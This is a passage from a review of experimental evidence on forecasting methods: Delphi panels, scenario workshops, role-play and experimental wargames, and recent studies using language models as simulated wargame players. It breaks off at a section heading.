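Sharing panellists' reasons ought to help more than sharing only the median answer. An expert with an unusual answer who sees only the median learns just that most of the others disagree, and the easiest response is to give way. If one panellist writes that a weapon needs a component that only two firms in the world can make, the others can check whether they had considered that, and a lone panellist with a good argument can persuade the majority.

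Dalkey's experiments did not show that exchanging reasons makes a panel's answers more accurate. In one experiment, students whose answers fell outside the middle half had to write down their reasons, and the organisers summarised these for everybody before the third round. Another group went through the same rounds without seeing any reasons. Dalkey concluded that the reasons had produced no greater improvement. He also compared questionnaire groups with face-to-face discussion. The questionnaire groups did exchange reasons, but their answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that.

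The controlled test is evidence against long exchanges of reasons on almanac questions, but not much more. It was small, and few students are likely to have had a good argument about how many women served in the Marines at the end of the Second World War. A panel of specialists with different knowledge has more to exchange. Bedford, who ran a Delphi study of home communication services for Bell Canada in 1972, found the written comments more useful than the numbers and replaced the statistical feedback with structured argument between contrasting groups. However, he was judging usefulness and had no outcomes to measure accuracy against. The argument for exchanging reasons is sensible, but these experiments neither confirm nor refute it.

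### How panels go wrong

Because the median pulls panelists' answers strongly toward it, the answers converge much faster than they improve. Dalkey found that for a given amount of disagreement, the group's error was larger in the second round than in the first, and he concluded that "too much convergence has occurred". A reader who takes a narrow final range as a measure of uncertainty will therefore be too confident.

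He also found a partial remedy. In two experiments he asked each student for a low, a middle and a high estimate instead of a single number. The combined distribution for each group was on average three times as wide as the spread of single answers, and about wide enough to account for the groups' actual errors. The students had known how unsure they were, but single estimates gave them no way to report it.

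Dropout can produce agreement without anyone changing their mind. Suppose eight experts put the chance of an attack at 30% and four put it at 5%, for an average of about 22%. If three of the four sceptics leave because they think the exercise is silly, the average rises to 27% and the panel looks more united. In Bedford's study, the people who dropped out had been considerably more critical of it than those who stayed. Sackman found no other research on who leaves, even though dropout was common. He cites one study in which only 19% of those invited answered the first round, and the forecaster Joseph Martino's estimate that half or fewer usually do.

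Vague questions make a Delphi panel less reliable because experts can interpret them differently. Sackman imagines a panel asked when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace. An expert thinking of printed books could answer the sixteenth century, one thinking of radio the 1920s, and one thinking of computers in every home a future date. He also cites a real study of cashless payment in which the experts' first estimates of the average transaction value ranged from one cent to $100. With a range that wide, the experts were probably not all picturing the same thing. Feedback then brings the estimates closer together, but the experts may still be answering different questions.

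Long questionnaires encourage quick guesses. Sackman timed himself as a panellist on Bell Canada's study, whose director had promised that the 207 questions would take no more than an hour. He took 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds a question, and told the director that he had no confidence in his own answers.

The choice of panelists can determine a Delphi study's result. In the early 1970s the consulting firm Arthur D. Little used Delphi for the US government to find a safe level of exposure to asbestos. According to a *New Yorker* article that Sackman quotes, every member of the health panel except Dr Selikoff had been a paid consultant to the asbestos industry or had taken its money for research. Selikoff asked why anyone was guessing about the effects when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already measured them. Delphi keeps panelists anonymous, which makes it hard for outsiders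 to notice such conflicts of interest.

Even an honest panel can converge on a wrong figure if its briefing contains one. In a 1938 study that Sackman reproduces, the psychologist Douglas McGregor asked people to forecast the next year's membership of the American Communist Party. One group of 246 answered first with no information and later again after seeing figures that were five times too high. A second group of 376 saw the correct figures.

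| Past membership figures the forecasters had | Middle half of their forecasts |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Correct | 33,000 to 38,000 |
| Five times too high | 160,000 to 180,000 |

Proportionally, the misled forecasters agreed with each other almost as closely as the well-informed ones did. This was a single questionnaire rather than a Delphi panel, but showing the misled group its own median seems unlikely to have exposed the mistake.

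### Sackman's case against Delphi

By 1974 Sackman had looked at about 150 Delphi studies, and he recommended that companies and governments stop using the method until experiments had shown that it worked. He argued that most of the studies ignored standards that psychologists applied to ordinary questionnaires. They did not report how they had chosen their experts or what their margins of error were, and they hardly ever checked a forecast against what happened. He attributed the agreement they reported to group pressure.

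Sackman also doubted that experts were needed. When Bedford gave the same questions to 26 experts and 25 housewives, their answers were very similar. Over several years, Sackman's own students put a set of future inventions in roughly the same order as the experts on Gordon and Helmer's 1964 long-range Delphi, with a typical correlation of about 0.70. But similar answers can differ in accuracy, and the studies that measured accuracy found that better-informed people did slightly better. In a 1950 study, the more knowledgeable half of a group of 26 got 56% of short-term predictions right and the other half 50%. In Campbell's study, the more experienced groups were more accurate in 20 comparisons and less accurate in 10. These samples are too small to show that expertise makes no difference, but they suggest that it doesn't make a large one on such questions.

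Another dispute concerns a 1969 study in which two groups of experts separately dated the same 55 future events. For events they expected before 1990, the gap between the two groups' medians had a standard deviation of about three and a half years. Martino called this a high degree of consistency. Sackman replied that it left a margin of seven years either way, which is poor for events no more than about twenty years off. His margin is somewhat too wide, because the gap contains the random error of both panels. If the two are equally noisy, one panel's share is about two and a half years, which makes the margin five years either way. The comparison measures only whether the panels agree, not whether their dates are accurate.

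Defenders of Delphi argue that, like a ruler, it does not need testing every time somebody uses it. Sackman replies convincingly that a questionnaire differs from a ruler because its results depend on who answers it, how the organisers word it and what the respondents see between rounds. A better defence is that most of his complaints apply at least as strongly to the alternatives. Committees also choose their members from among friends, answer vague questions and lose people who disagree, and they rarely leave a record of what each member thought at the start.

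Sackman's complaint that nobody can check Delphi forecasts applies to vague questions, which a panel can avoid. Rowe and Wright had far more experiments to review in 1999 than Sackman had in 1974. The results do not support his suspicion that the method is worthless, but they do support his view that a panel's agreement is not evidence of its accuracy. His recommendation had little effect, however. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a survey of the literature sixty years after Dalkey and Helmer's paper, observes that people often treat expert consensus from a Delphi panel as "evidence".

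Organisers could make that habit less risky, with almost no extra work, by publishing the first-round answers alongside the final ones. Once the outcome is known, anyone could then check whether the later rounds improved on the first-round average.

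## Experiments on scenario exercises

Scenario workshops produce stories, whereas Delphi panels usually produce numbers, and people are poor judges of how likely a story is. Suppose a terrorist group can attack with a new weapon only if it recruits a capable engineer, obtains the materials, builds a working device, avoids arrest and gets the device to its target. Suppose also that each step has an 80% chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. Each step sounds likely, and each added detail makes the attack easier to picture, but each required step also lowers the chance that the whole plot succeeds, which is only 33% with all five.

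Two events can never be more probable together than either is alone. Judging the combination more likely is called the conjunction error, and trained forecasters make it too.

### An invasion of Poland

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The first group's average was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, although the second event is only one of the ways the first could happen.

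The forecasters made the same mistake on a question about oil, and Canadian students made it on one about floods. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few high guesses when most are very low.

| Outcome | Estimate for the outcome alone | Cause added to the story | Estimate for cause and outcome together |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
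| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

Most of the errors seem to come from the causal link between the two events. In another experiment, 58% of students thought it more probable that a man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, the error rate fell to 29%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it natural to start with how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, which is a high figure, and then don't lower it enough to allow for the cause being unlikely.

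The Istanbul result can be read more charitably. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, and we can't tell from the two averages which group was further from the truth. Forecasters who considered only the break in relations may not have thought of Poland. If so, their 0.14% was too low, and the story usefully reminded the other group of a real danger. Neither event happened in 1983, but such unlikely events seldom happen, so the outcome doesn't show which estimate was better. Psychologists have also argued at length about the wider research on biases, and *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, by Collins, recounts the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's long campaign against it. A ministry that relies on such estimates still has a problem, because its estimate of a diplomatic break would depend on whether someone had mentioned Poland.

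Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability, but they object to using them as the main tool for estimating it. Besides the conjunction error, they point out that scenarios make outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more probable than equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. For example, a system with ten independent safeguards, all of them essential and each with a 7% chance of failing, will break down 52% of the time. Because no single failure makes much of a story, participants in a workshop on the same system would probably focus on a five-step attack that succeeds 33% of the time.

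### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

The Istanbul forecasters read one sentence each, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts do something much closer to a workshop. He reports the results in chapter 7 of his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most of the book scores experts' forecasts of world events one, three or five years ahead, though *Long range subjective probability* also uses questions from the project that took until 2022 to resolve. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the main finding that experts did barely better than chance. However, "foxes", who are open-minded and self-critical, consistently beat "hedgehogs", who hold rigidly to one doctrine.

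Scenario consultants promise to make people more like foxes. Tetlock tried their method on his experts, using the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy as subjects. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open* on Bet On It.

Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100%, as they must when exactly one of the outcomes will happen. Afterwards, they rated every outcome as more likely. For Canada, the average expert's probabilities added up to 158%.

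Tetlock's explanation is that the exercise breaks one vague possibility into several vivid ones. "Canada breaks up" becomes a story in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario and Alberta looks towards the United States. Participants give each version its own probability because it is plausible and takes effort to imagine, and they find it harder to keep the remaining possibilities in mind.

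Some invented numbers show how this can hurt a forecast. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. The expert then works through four ways it might break up and gives each 19.5%, without changing the 80%. The total is now 158%. An analyst who notices might divide everything by 1.58 to bring the total back to 100%, but the chance of a break-up would then be 49%. Canada did stay together, so the expert's Brier score for a break-up would have worsened from 0.04 to 0.24, about the same as for a 50% forecast.

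The real experts also became less accurate, because the exercise raised their probabilities for things that did not happen. Foxes who specialised in the country under discussion were affected most. Hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd hypotheticals. Specialists can probably supply convincing detail for almost any scenario, and foxes are willing to take it seriously. This is a problem for workshop organisers, who would sensibly invite open-minded specialists.

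The loss of accuracy is limited evidence against scenario exercises, because it depends on what happened afterwards. An exercise that makes upheaval seem more likely will make forecasts less accurate if the country stays together and more accurate if it breaks up. Tetlock tested only two topics, which is too few to show that scenario exercises usually reduce accuracy. Probabilities that add up to 158%, however, are a mistake whatever happens to Canada.

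Some scenario planners would object to using probabilities in scenario exercises at all. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) argue that people can legitimately assign probabilities only in a "small world", where they can list everything that might happen, and that scenarios are for the "large world", where they can't. Their argument doesn't justify the probabilities that Tetlock's experts gave, though. If the experts' list of Canada's futures was incomplete, their probabilities should have added up to less than 100%, to leave room for futures they had missed.

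Training can apparently prevent the error that Tetlock found in scenario exercises. *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, by Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, cites work by Mellers and colleagues in which volunteers learned to imagine new futures before forecasting geopolitical events, and their Brier scores improved significantly. The same training taught them not to over-predict change and not to let probabilities total more than 100%, so it is unclear whether imagining the futures or these other lessons improved their scores.

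### Managers judging roads, ports and railways

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied people whose answers would feed into real plans, whereas Tetlock's experts had no decision to make. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which wanted advice on investments for the next 30 years. The participants included company executives, government planners and academics.

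The researchers prepared four scenarios and randomly assigned each participant to one, keeping the mix of professions similar in every group. Each group of 10 to 15 read its scenario, watched a video about it and discussed what the region would need in that future. Participants then used poker chips to divide 100 points among the proposed investments, and vetoed one to three they thought wasteful. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios and heard how the other groups had voted. In the first two workshops, participants said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They did this before the workshop, after their own scenario and at the end of the day.

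Participants changed many of their judgements, but their confidence stayed about the same. At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements had changed by the end of the day, while average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814. At the first workshop, 46% of answers were "highly certain" both before and after.

Two earlier experiments on students, both described by Phadnis and colleagues, had opposite results on confidence. In Schoemaker's 1993 experiment, MBA students widened the ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios. In Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 experiment, psychology students became more confident in their fifty-year forecasts. Only the second had a control group. Together, the three results give little reason to think that scenarios cure overconfidence, which is one of the main things consultants sell them for.

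The scenario that participants had worked on did influence their views. At the port, when people changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in its favour, against 47% of changes overall. For investments that the group had found wasteful, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, against 53% overall. Part of this match is built into the method, because people's own chips helped to decide what counted as useful. Even so, the result is worrying for anyone who wants a forecast, because the groups got their scenarios by lot, so a person's scenario carried no information about the next 30 years. A workshop that dwells on one vivid future may leave its members leaning towards policies that suit that future only because they spent time on it.

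Participants were less likely to change judgements they had been completely certain of beforehand. At the port, they changed 37% of these judgements, compared with 71% of all judgements. Like the holdouts on a Delphi panel, those who kept their judgements may have been well informed or just stubborn, and the study has no outcome data to show which.

The most favorable result for scenario planning came from the third workshop, at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money for a type of infrastructure without naming projects. After the workshop, support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and support for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. This shift toward flexibility is sensible if nobody can forecast 30 years ahead.

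None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. People who answer the same questionnaire twice, several days apart, will change some of their answers anyway, so the large number of changed judgements is weak evidence that the workshops had an effect. The shift towards flexibility is harder to attribute to chance, since it went in one direction. But participants in the workshops had to sort investments into those that were useful in most scenarios and those that depended on one, and the questionnaire described how flexible each option was, so some participants may have guessed what the organisers hoped to hear.

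### Forecasts inside scenarios about Syrian refugees

Wicke and colleagues checked whether the events in people's scenarios happened, which hardly anyone else has done. In early December 2015 they asked 40 final-year students at a Turkish university to imagine that Turkey had banned all Syrian refugees, and to write scenarios for the following six months. The students had learned a brainstorming technique that intelligence analysts use, in which people write down every idea without censoring themselves. Turkey made the decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could compare the scenarios with events from January to June 2016.

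The students wrote 135 scenarios. Nobody had asked them for forecasts, but the researchers found 176 in the students' first scenarios alone, and 35 of the 40 students made at least one. Of the 176 forecasts, 44% came true within the six months. Students who made more forecasts were neither more nor less accurate.

Wicke and colleagues conclude that brainstorming looks like a reasonable way to forecast such a crisis. The figure of 44% can't support that, because they had nothing to compare it with. It would be excellent for bold, specific predictions but poor for safe ones. The coders classed 78% of the forecasts as general, including one that other countries would help Syria. Another student wrote that the ban might affect the unemployment rate but didn't say in which direction. No student gave a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. A second group of students who listed what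 they expected without using scenarios would have made the result much more informative.

However, the researchers marked a forecast as wrong whenever they found no reliable report that it had come true, so the real figure may be somewhat higher. The students were also writing in a foreign language and had no special knowledge of the subject.

The researchers also rated the stories on criteria for good scenarios from the literature, including coherence, background and clear links between causes and outcomes. Almost all the stories (98.5%) scored high for coherence, and more than half scored high on each of the other criteria. The same qualities made the scenario of an invasion of Poland persuasive in Istanbul. The researchers did not test whether students with better-rated scenarios made more accurate forecasts, and Tversky and Kahneman's work gives no reason to expect that they would.

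### The reply that scenarios widen thinking

Most practitioners would say that these experiments test the wrong thing, because a workshop succeeds if people leave it able to imagine more and ready to act sooner when the world changes. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) quotes the futurist Herman Kahn's phrase for what scenarios offer, "ersatz experience", a substitute for the real experience that nobody had at the dawn of nuclear weapons. According to a review that Wicke and colleagues cite, intelligence analysts also learn some techniques mainly for generating scenarios and others mainly for prediction.

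Experiments can test whether scenario exercises widen participants' thinking, but researchers have run surprisingly few. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, found that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works. Derbyshire and colleagues count 23 ways of building scenarios, few of which anyone has tested. The literature offers success stories instead, which *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* dismisses as "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" because they don't show when the method fails.

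Some of the reluctance to run experiments is principled. Derbyshire and colleagues quote the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's objection that a laboratory strips out the complexity that determines how organisations behave. They disagree with his conclusion, and their examples of what is at stake support their position. If scenario planning is supposed to succeed where ordinary forecasting tools fail, someone has to produce evidence that it does.

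The best experimental evidence on scenario exercises comes from *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024). Participants played a business simulation over many rounds, in which the strategy that worked at first stopped working and they had to find another. Those who had imagined several different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy, which is unfortunate because successful organisations most need help reconsidering their approach.

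There is experimental evidence that scenarios loosen people's attachment to their existing views. Whether this helps depends on whether change is coming, and the rules of Healey and Hodgkinson's game guaranteed that it was. By contrast, Canada's history meant that Tetlock's experts would do worse by taking change seriously. Both results fit the idea that imagining other futures makes people more ready to believe in change, whether or not it is coming. Security officials need to become readier for the changes that will happen without also chasing the ones that won't. An experiment could test whether scenarios do this by giving half the players a market that shifts and the other half one that doesn't, and checking whether scenarios help the first group more than they hurt the second.

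The special issue of *California Management Review* that Chermack and colleagues introduce in 2026 contains four articles, none of them a controlled experiment. One sets out how planners could make better use of intuition, and another combines scenarios with mathematical models of investment. A third examines the public reports of 24 large Australian companies that use scenarios for climate risk. Most of the companies gave few details of how they had built their scenarios or what decisions had followed, and only some reported a concrete change in investment or business model. If scenario exercises reliably widened participants' thinking, one would hope to see more evidence of it in these reports, though companies may not publish everything they decide.

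The fourth study is of NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose leaders rejected the scenario in which the center worked with companies and foreign partners. The study reports that the idea caught on anyway. The center later formed strategic alliances, appointed a chief technologist and entered partnerships with industry, and its staff adopted the vocabulary of the scenarios. This is the kind of slow change of mind that defenders of scenario exercises have in mind, and a laboratory experiment would not detect it. But commercial spaceflight was growing throughout those years, and the center would have had to adapt to it even without a scenario exercise.

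In their introduction, Chermack and colleagues write that scenarios can help compensate for narrow thinking and overconfidence. The six editors include Phadnis, whose field studies found no change in confidence, and Schoemaker, whose students became less confident. The editors acknowledge that scenario quality varies widely and that the field lacks objective standards for judging it. They call for better ways to measure how scenarios affect people's thinking, but say there may be no single best way.

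Another response is to use scenarios to generate possibilities and a separate method to estimate their probabilities. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a proposal from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, has forecasters assign probabilities to questions drawn from scenarios. Organisers use the probabilities and the reasons for them to revise the scenarios, and reconsider a scenario's assumptions when a question resolves unexpectedly. A vivid scenario could still inflate the forecasts, since the forecasters may well have read it. But the method would produce dated predictions that can be scored, which the scenario workshops in these experiments almost never did.

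## Experiments on role-play and wargames

Participants in a scenario workshop describe what a government might do in a crisis. In a role-play, they act as the government, argue with the people playing the other side, and make the decision themselves. A role-play forecast treats the players' decision as a prediction, which can be checked once the real decision is known.

### Role-play against judgement and game theory

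Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested this on six real conflicts that had already ended. He built on earlier experiments by J. Scott Armstrong and took many of his figures for role-play and judgement from them.

Each conflict involved a few decision-makers with a lot at stake, and Green chose cases that participants were unlikely to recognise. The participants received a short description of the dispute, usually with the names changed, and a list of three to six possible decisions, including the one the parties had actually made.

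Some participants, mostly students, read the material and picked the decision they thought most likely. Green also emailed 558 game theorists, who use mathematics to study how people choose when the result depends on others' choices, and 21 sent predictions. Other participants, also mostly students, acted out the dispute. In the sessions Green ran himself, each player got one role and a name badge, and usually had an hour or less to meet the other parties, talk privately and reach a decision. The players then marked the option that matched their decision.

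Averaged over the six conflicts, 28% of forecasts from unaided judgement were right, compared with 37% from game theorists and 64% from role-plays. Picking options at random would have been right 27% of the time.

The game theorists did better than the students only because of one case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. Nobody played the customers or the regulator, so there was no other side to deal with. The game theorists got 84% right in this case, against 34% for unaided judgement and 76% for role-play. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, recalculated the averages without it and got about 28% for guessing, unaided judgement and game theory, and 61% for role-play.

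Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, tested game theorists' forecasts again. He dropped the drug case and added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast, such as disputes over a shared resource. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
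|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Pay of American football players | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
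| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-play did best in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than the game theorists, it would beat them in all eight only about once in 256 tries. The number of conflicts matters more here than the number of role-plays (105), because groups acting out the same description tend to make the same mistakes.

Most people would not have predicted these results. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics and conflict managers, how accurate each method would be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists, 40% for role-play by novices and 30% for novices' judgement.

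### The Euphrates dispute

The dispute between Iraq and Syria is the closest of the eight to a security crisis. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a dam it had built across the Euphrates, which reduced the flow into Iraq. Iraq depended on the river for almost all its water and threatened to bomb the dam. Both countries were military dictatorships aligned with the Soviet Union, and both were massing troops on the border. Saudi Arabia called them together to mediate.

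Green described the dispute between Syria and Iraq using a news digest of the time, and disguised the countries, turning Syria into "Midistan". Participants had to say whether Iraq would declare war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water. In reality, Syria released more water.

Of the 35 students who made predictions without role-playing, 18 chose the correct outcome and the other 17 expected war or bombing. Six of the eight game theorists and nine of the ten role-playing groups got it right. The role-players may have done better because those playing Syria had to decide whether the water was worth a war, while people who only read about the threats did not.

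Being given a role can change how people interpret the same facts. Green cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which people estimated a fair court judgement from identical papers. Those told to act for the complainant and those told to act for the defendant each interpreted the papers in their own side's favour, and their estimates differed. Real negotiators presumably show the same bias, and role-players may reproduce it where a neutral reader would not.

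Role descriptions alone do not seem to help, since Armstrong and a colleague found in earlier work that giving them to judges made no difference to the judges' accuracy. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) recommends having groups act out a conflict rather than asking forecasters to imagine themselves in each party's position. Across nine conflicts, the groups who acted were right 60% of the time.

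Rubel worries that players are too aggressive because no lives are at stake. The students in the Euphrates exercise had nothing to lose, and nearly all of them chose peace, but ten runs of one crisis are too few to settle the question.

### Using many role-plays together

A single role-play was wrong 38% of the time. Green got better forecasts by taking the most common decision across all the runs of a conflict, which was right for seven of the eight conflicts. The game theorists' most common forecast was right for three. In the telephone takeover, the most common decision was only narrowly right, with four of the ten groups reaching the real outcome.

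The failure was the artists' protest, in which the Dutch government gave in to the artists' demands. Four of the 14 groups reached that decision and nine others reached a similar one, so a manager who had seen the results would at least have known the likely direction of the outcome.

The proportion of groups reaching each decision can also serve as a rough probability. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between the publisher Wiley and the International Institute of Forecasters. People using unaided judgement put the chance of the contract being cancelled at 12%, while 42% of role-plays ended in cancellation. Both methods made agreement more likely, but the contract was cancelled. A 42% chance would still have justified preparing for that outcome. This is only one case, and eight conflicts are too few to show whether such proportions are well calibrated.

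### Experts and similar past cases

In *Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices on eight real conflicts. The experts' unaided forecasts were little better than the novices', or than guessing. Students' limited knowledge of conflicts may therefore not make them much worse judges than experts.

Experts did better when they had to use their knowledge in an organised way. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), experts recalled similar past conflicts, and an administrator turned this information into a forecast. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using unaided judgement. Working together did not make the experts' forecasts more accurate. Among experts who could think of at least two similar conflicts and had direct experience of the closest one,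 60% of forecasts were right, which is close to the figure for role-playing students.

Structured analogies can provide a base rate when nobody has collected the cases. The method suits pay disputes, because a mediator may have sat through dozens of them. For an unused weapon, there may be no expert with direct experience of two similar cases.

### What Green's results leave open

All the participants chose from a list that contained the right answer. For six of the eight conflicts, Green or Armstrong compiled the list after the dispute was over. A ministry facing a live crisis would have to write its own list, which might omit the decision that is eventually made. This matters less for role-play than for judgement, because players can in principle reach a decision nobody listed. But Green's players knew the options beforehand, so the experiments do not show how often players would reach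 an unlisted decision.

The conflicts were also narrower than the problems security workshops deal with. Seven of the eight were commercial, industrial or domestic, and in all eight the parties were known and the dispute was under way. The role-plays therefore estimated what the parties would decide in that situation, but not how likely the situation was to arise. For example, if 60% of groups launch an attack in a simulated crisis, and that crisis has a 2% chance of happening this year, the estimated chance of an attack by that route is 1.2%.

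Six game theorists refused to take part in the experiments because they considered game theory inappropriate for the task, and one wrote that most theorists see it as a guide to how people should act. The 21 who did take part may not have used much game theory. Students who rated their explanations for signs of it gave them an average of 2.2 out of 10. The experiments therefore tested the forecasts of game theorists more than game theory itself, but a government that hired game theorists as forecasters would get much the same kind of forecasts.

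The biggest weakness of this evidence is that it comes from one small group of researchers. Armstrong devised the original experiments, collaborated with Green and defended Green's 2002 study in print, though he also asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat it. In 2005 Green could find no research except his own and Armstrong's that compared the accuracy of reasonable alternative methods, and the two also produced the 2007 and 2011 studies. No outside team seems to have repeated the work since. The gap between 62% and 31% is large enough that a replication would probably find some advantage for role-play, but researchers who invent a method often get better results with it than others do.

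Green also gives an example of how hard it is to act on such a forecast. In 1999 the New Zealand company Contact Energy had its executives role-play rival electricity generators in a newly divided market. The players behaved so differently from how the executives expected competitors to behave that the executives ignored the results. According to the manager Green interviewed, the role-play had been right and ignoring it was costly. Green does not report how many companies followed a role-play and regretted it.

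### Wargames run as experiments

Green compared role-plays with reality, whereas researchers running experimental wargames compare runs with each other. They write a scenario, change one feature to create different versions, and randomly assign teams to each version. If enough teams play each one, a difference in their decisions probably comes from the changed feature rather than from who was playing.

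American researchers have built a wargame about cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. Groups of four to six players act as the cabinet of a fictional state whose neighbour has seized part of its territory. Some groups learn that their own nuclear command system is vulnerable to hacking, some that they can hack the enemy's, some both, and some neither. Every group then faces a worse version of the crisis, with an invasion and nuclear threats. Facilitators read from a script and may not add anything. The game takes about three hours, and more than 500 people have played it in over 100 runs.

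Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a similar experiment with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams played advisers to the US president during a 2026 stand-off between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. They first set rules for using a new AI-controlled weapon. Randomly assigned briefings described the weapon as more or less accurate and its crew as well or poorly trained. In the second move, the weapon misfired and killed Chinese militiamen, and the teams had to respond. China wanted to escalate in some games and to maintain the status quo in others.

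China's attitude affected what the teams did. The researchers found no effect from the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. This is surprising, since officials might be expected to be more careful with an inaccurate weapon, but an experiment with 48 teams could easily miss a real effect. If about 24 teams had each version of the weapon, and half of all teams would normally take some action, the two groups would have to differ by about 28 percentage points for the result to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 20 points, the experiment would miss it about seven times in ten.

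Experimental games improve on ordinary ones because the results don't depend on players behaving exactly as governments would. If players are too aggressive in both versions of a game, the comparison may still show which version is more dangerous, but not how dangerous either is. A change that raises nuclear use from 40% to 60% of runs could raise the real risk a lot or hardly at all.

The designers get this control by leaving out most of the interaction. In both games the teams play against a script, and nothing they do in the first part affects the second. The UK Ministry of Defence thinks a wargame differs from a discussion because players face the consequences of their decisions, and Armstrong considers role-play most suitable for conflicts in which the parties interact. Green's success rates therefore can't be carried over to these games. The games' results also need to be checked against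 real decisions, which a fictional war does not provide.

### Language models as players

Experts are expensive and hard to gather, so researchers have begun using language models instead. A model can play a game thousands of times in a day. How useful these games are for forecasting human decisions depends on how closely the models' choices match people's.

Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of experts in the game about the Taiwan Strait, and ran 80 games for each set-up. For each of the 21 possible actions, they compared how often the model teams and the human teams chose it. They found no significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts overstate the agreement, because with only 48 human teams many real differences would not reach significance.

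Unlike experts, the simulated players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change its decisions. When the researchers had the models write longer discussions, the teams chose more aggressive actions. These older models are much weaker than current ones, so their exact scores are mainly of historical interest.

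In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on four crisis simulations that American universities had run with students. The simulations covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. For each country or organisation, the players chose one economic, one security and one political action from a menu. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second.

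Each menu had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would agree with the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The models' agreement in the second round was therefore about what guessing would produce. The comparison may be unfair to the models, though, because the students discussed the first-round results before choosing again, while the researchers' published prompt has the model choose for both rounds at once.

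The study also doesn't measure how often two groups of students would make the same choice, because it has only about one student decision for each party and type of action. If two groups agreed half the time, the best models' 54% in the first round would be as good as a human substitute could do.

In *Not Yet* (2026), humans and language models competed directly in a Colonel Blotto tournament, where each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields. Humans won, even when the tournament contained equal numbers of human and model strategies. The models' strategies were plausible but less well suited to those of the other players. The researchers concluded that the models were "not reliable substitutes for human subjects". Security games also require players to anticipate an opponent.

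### How much the prompt decides

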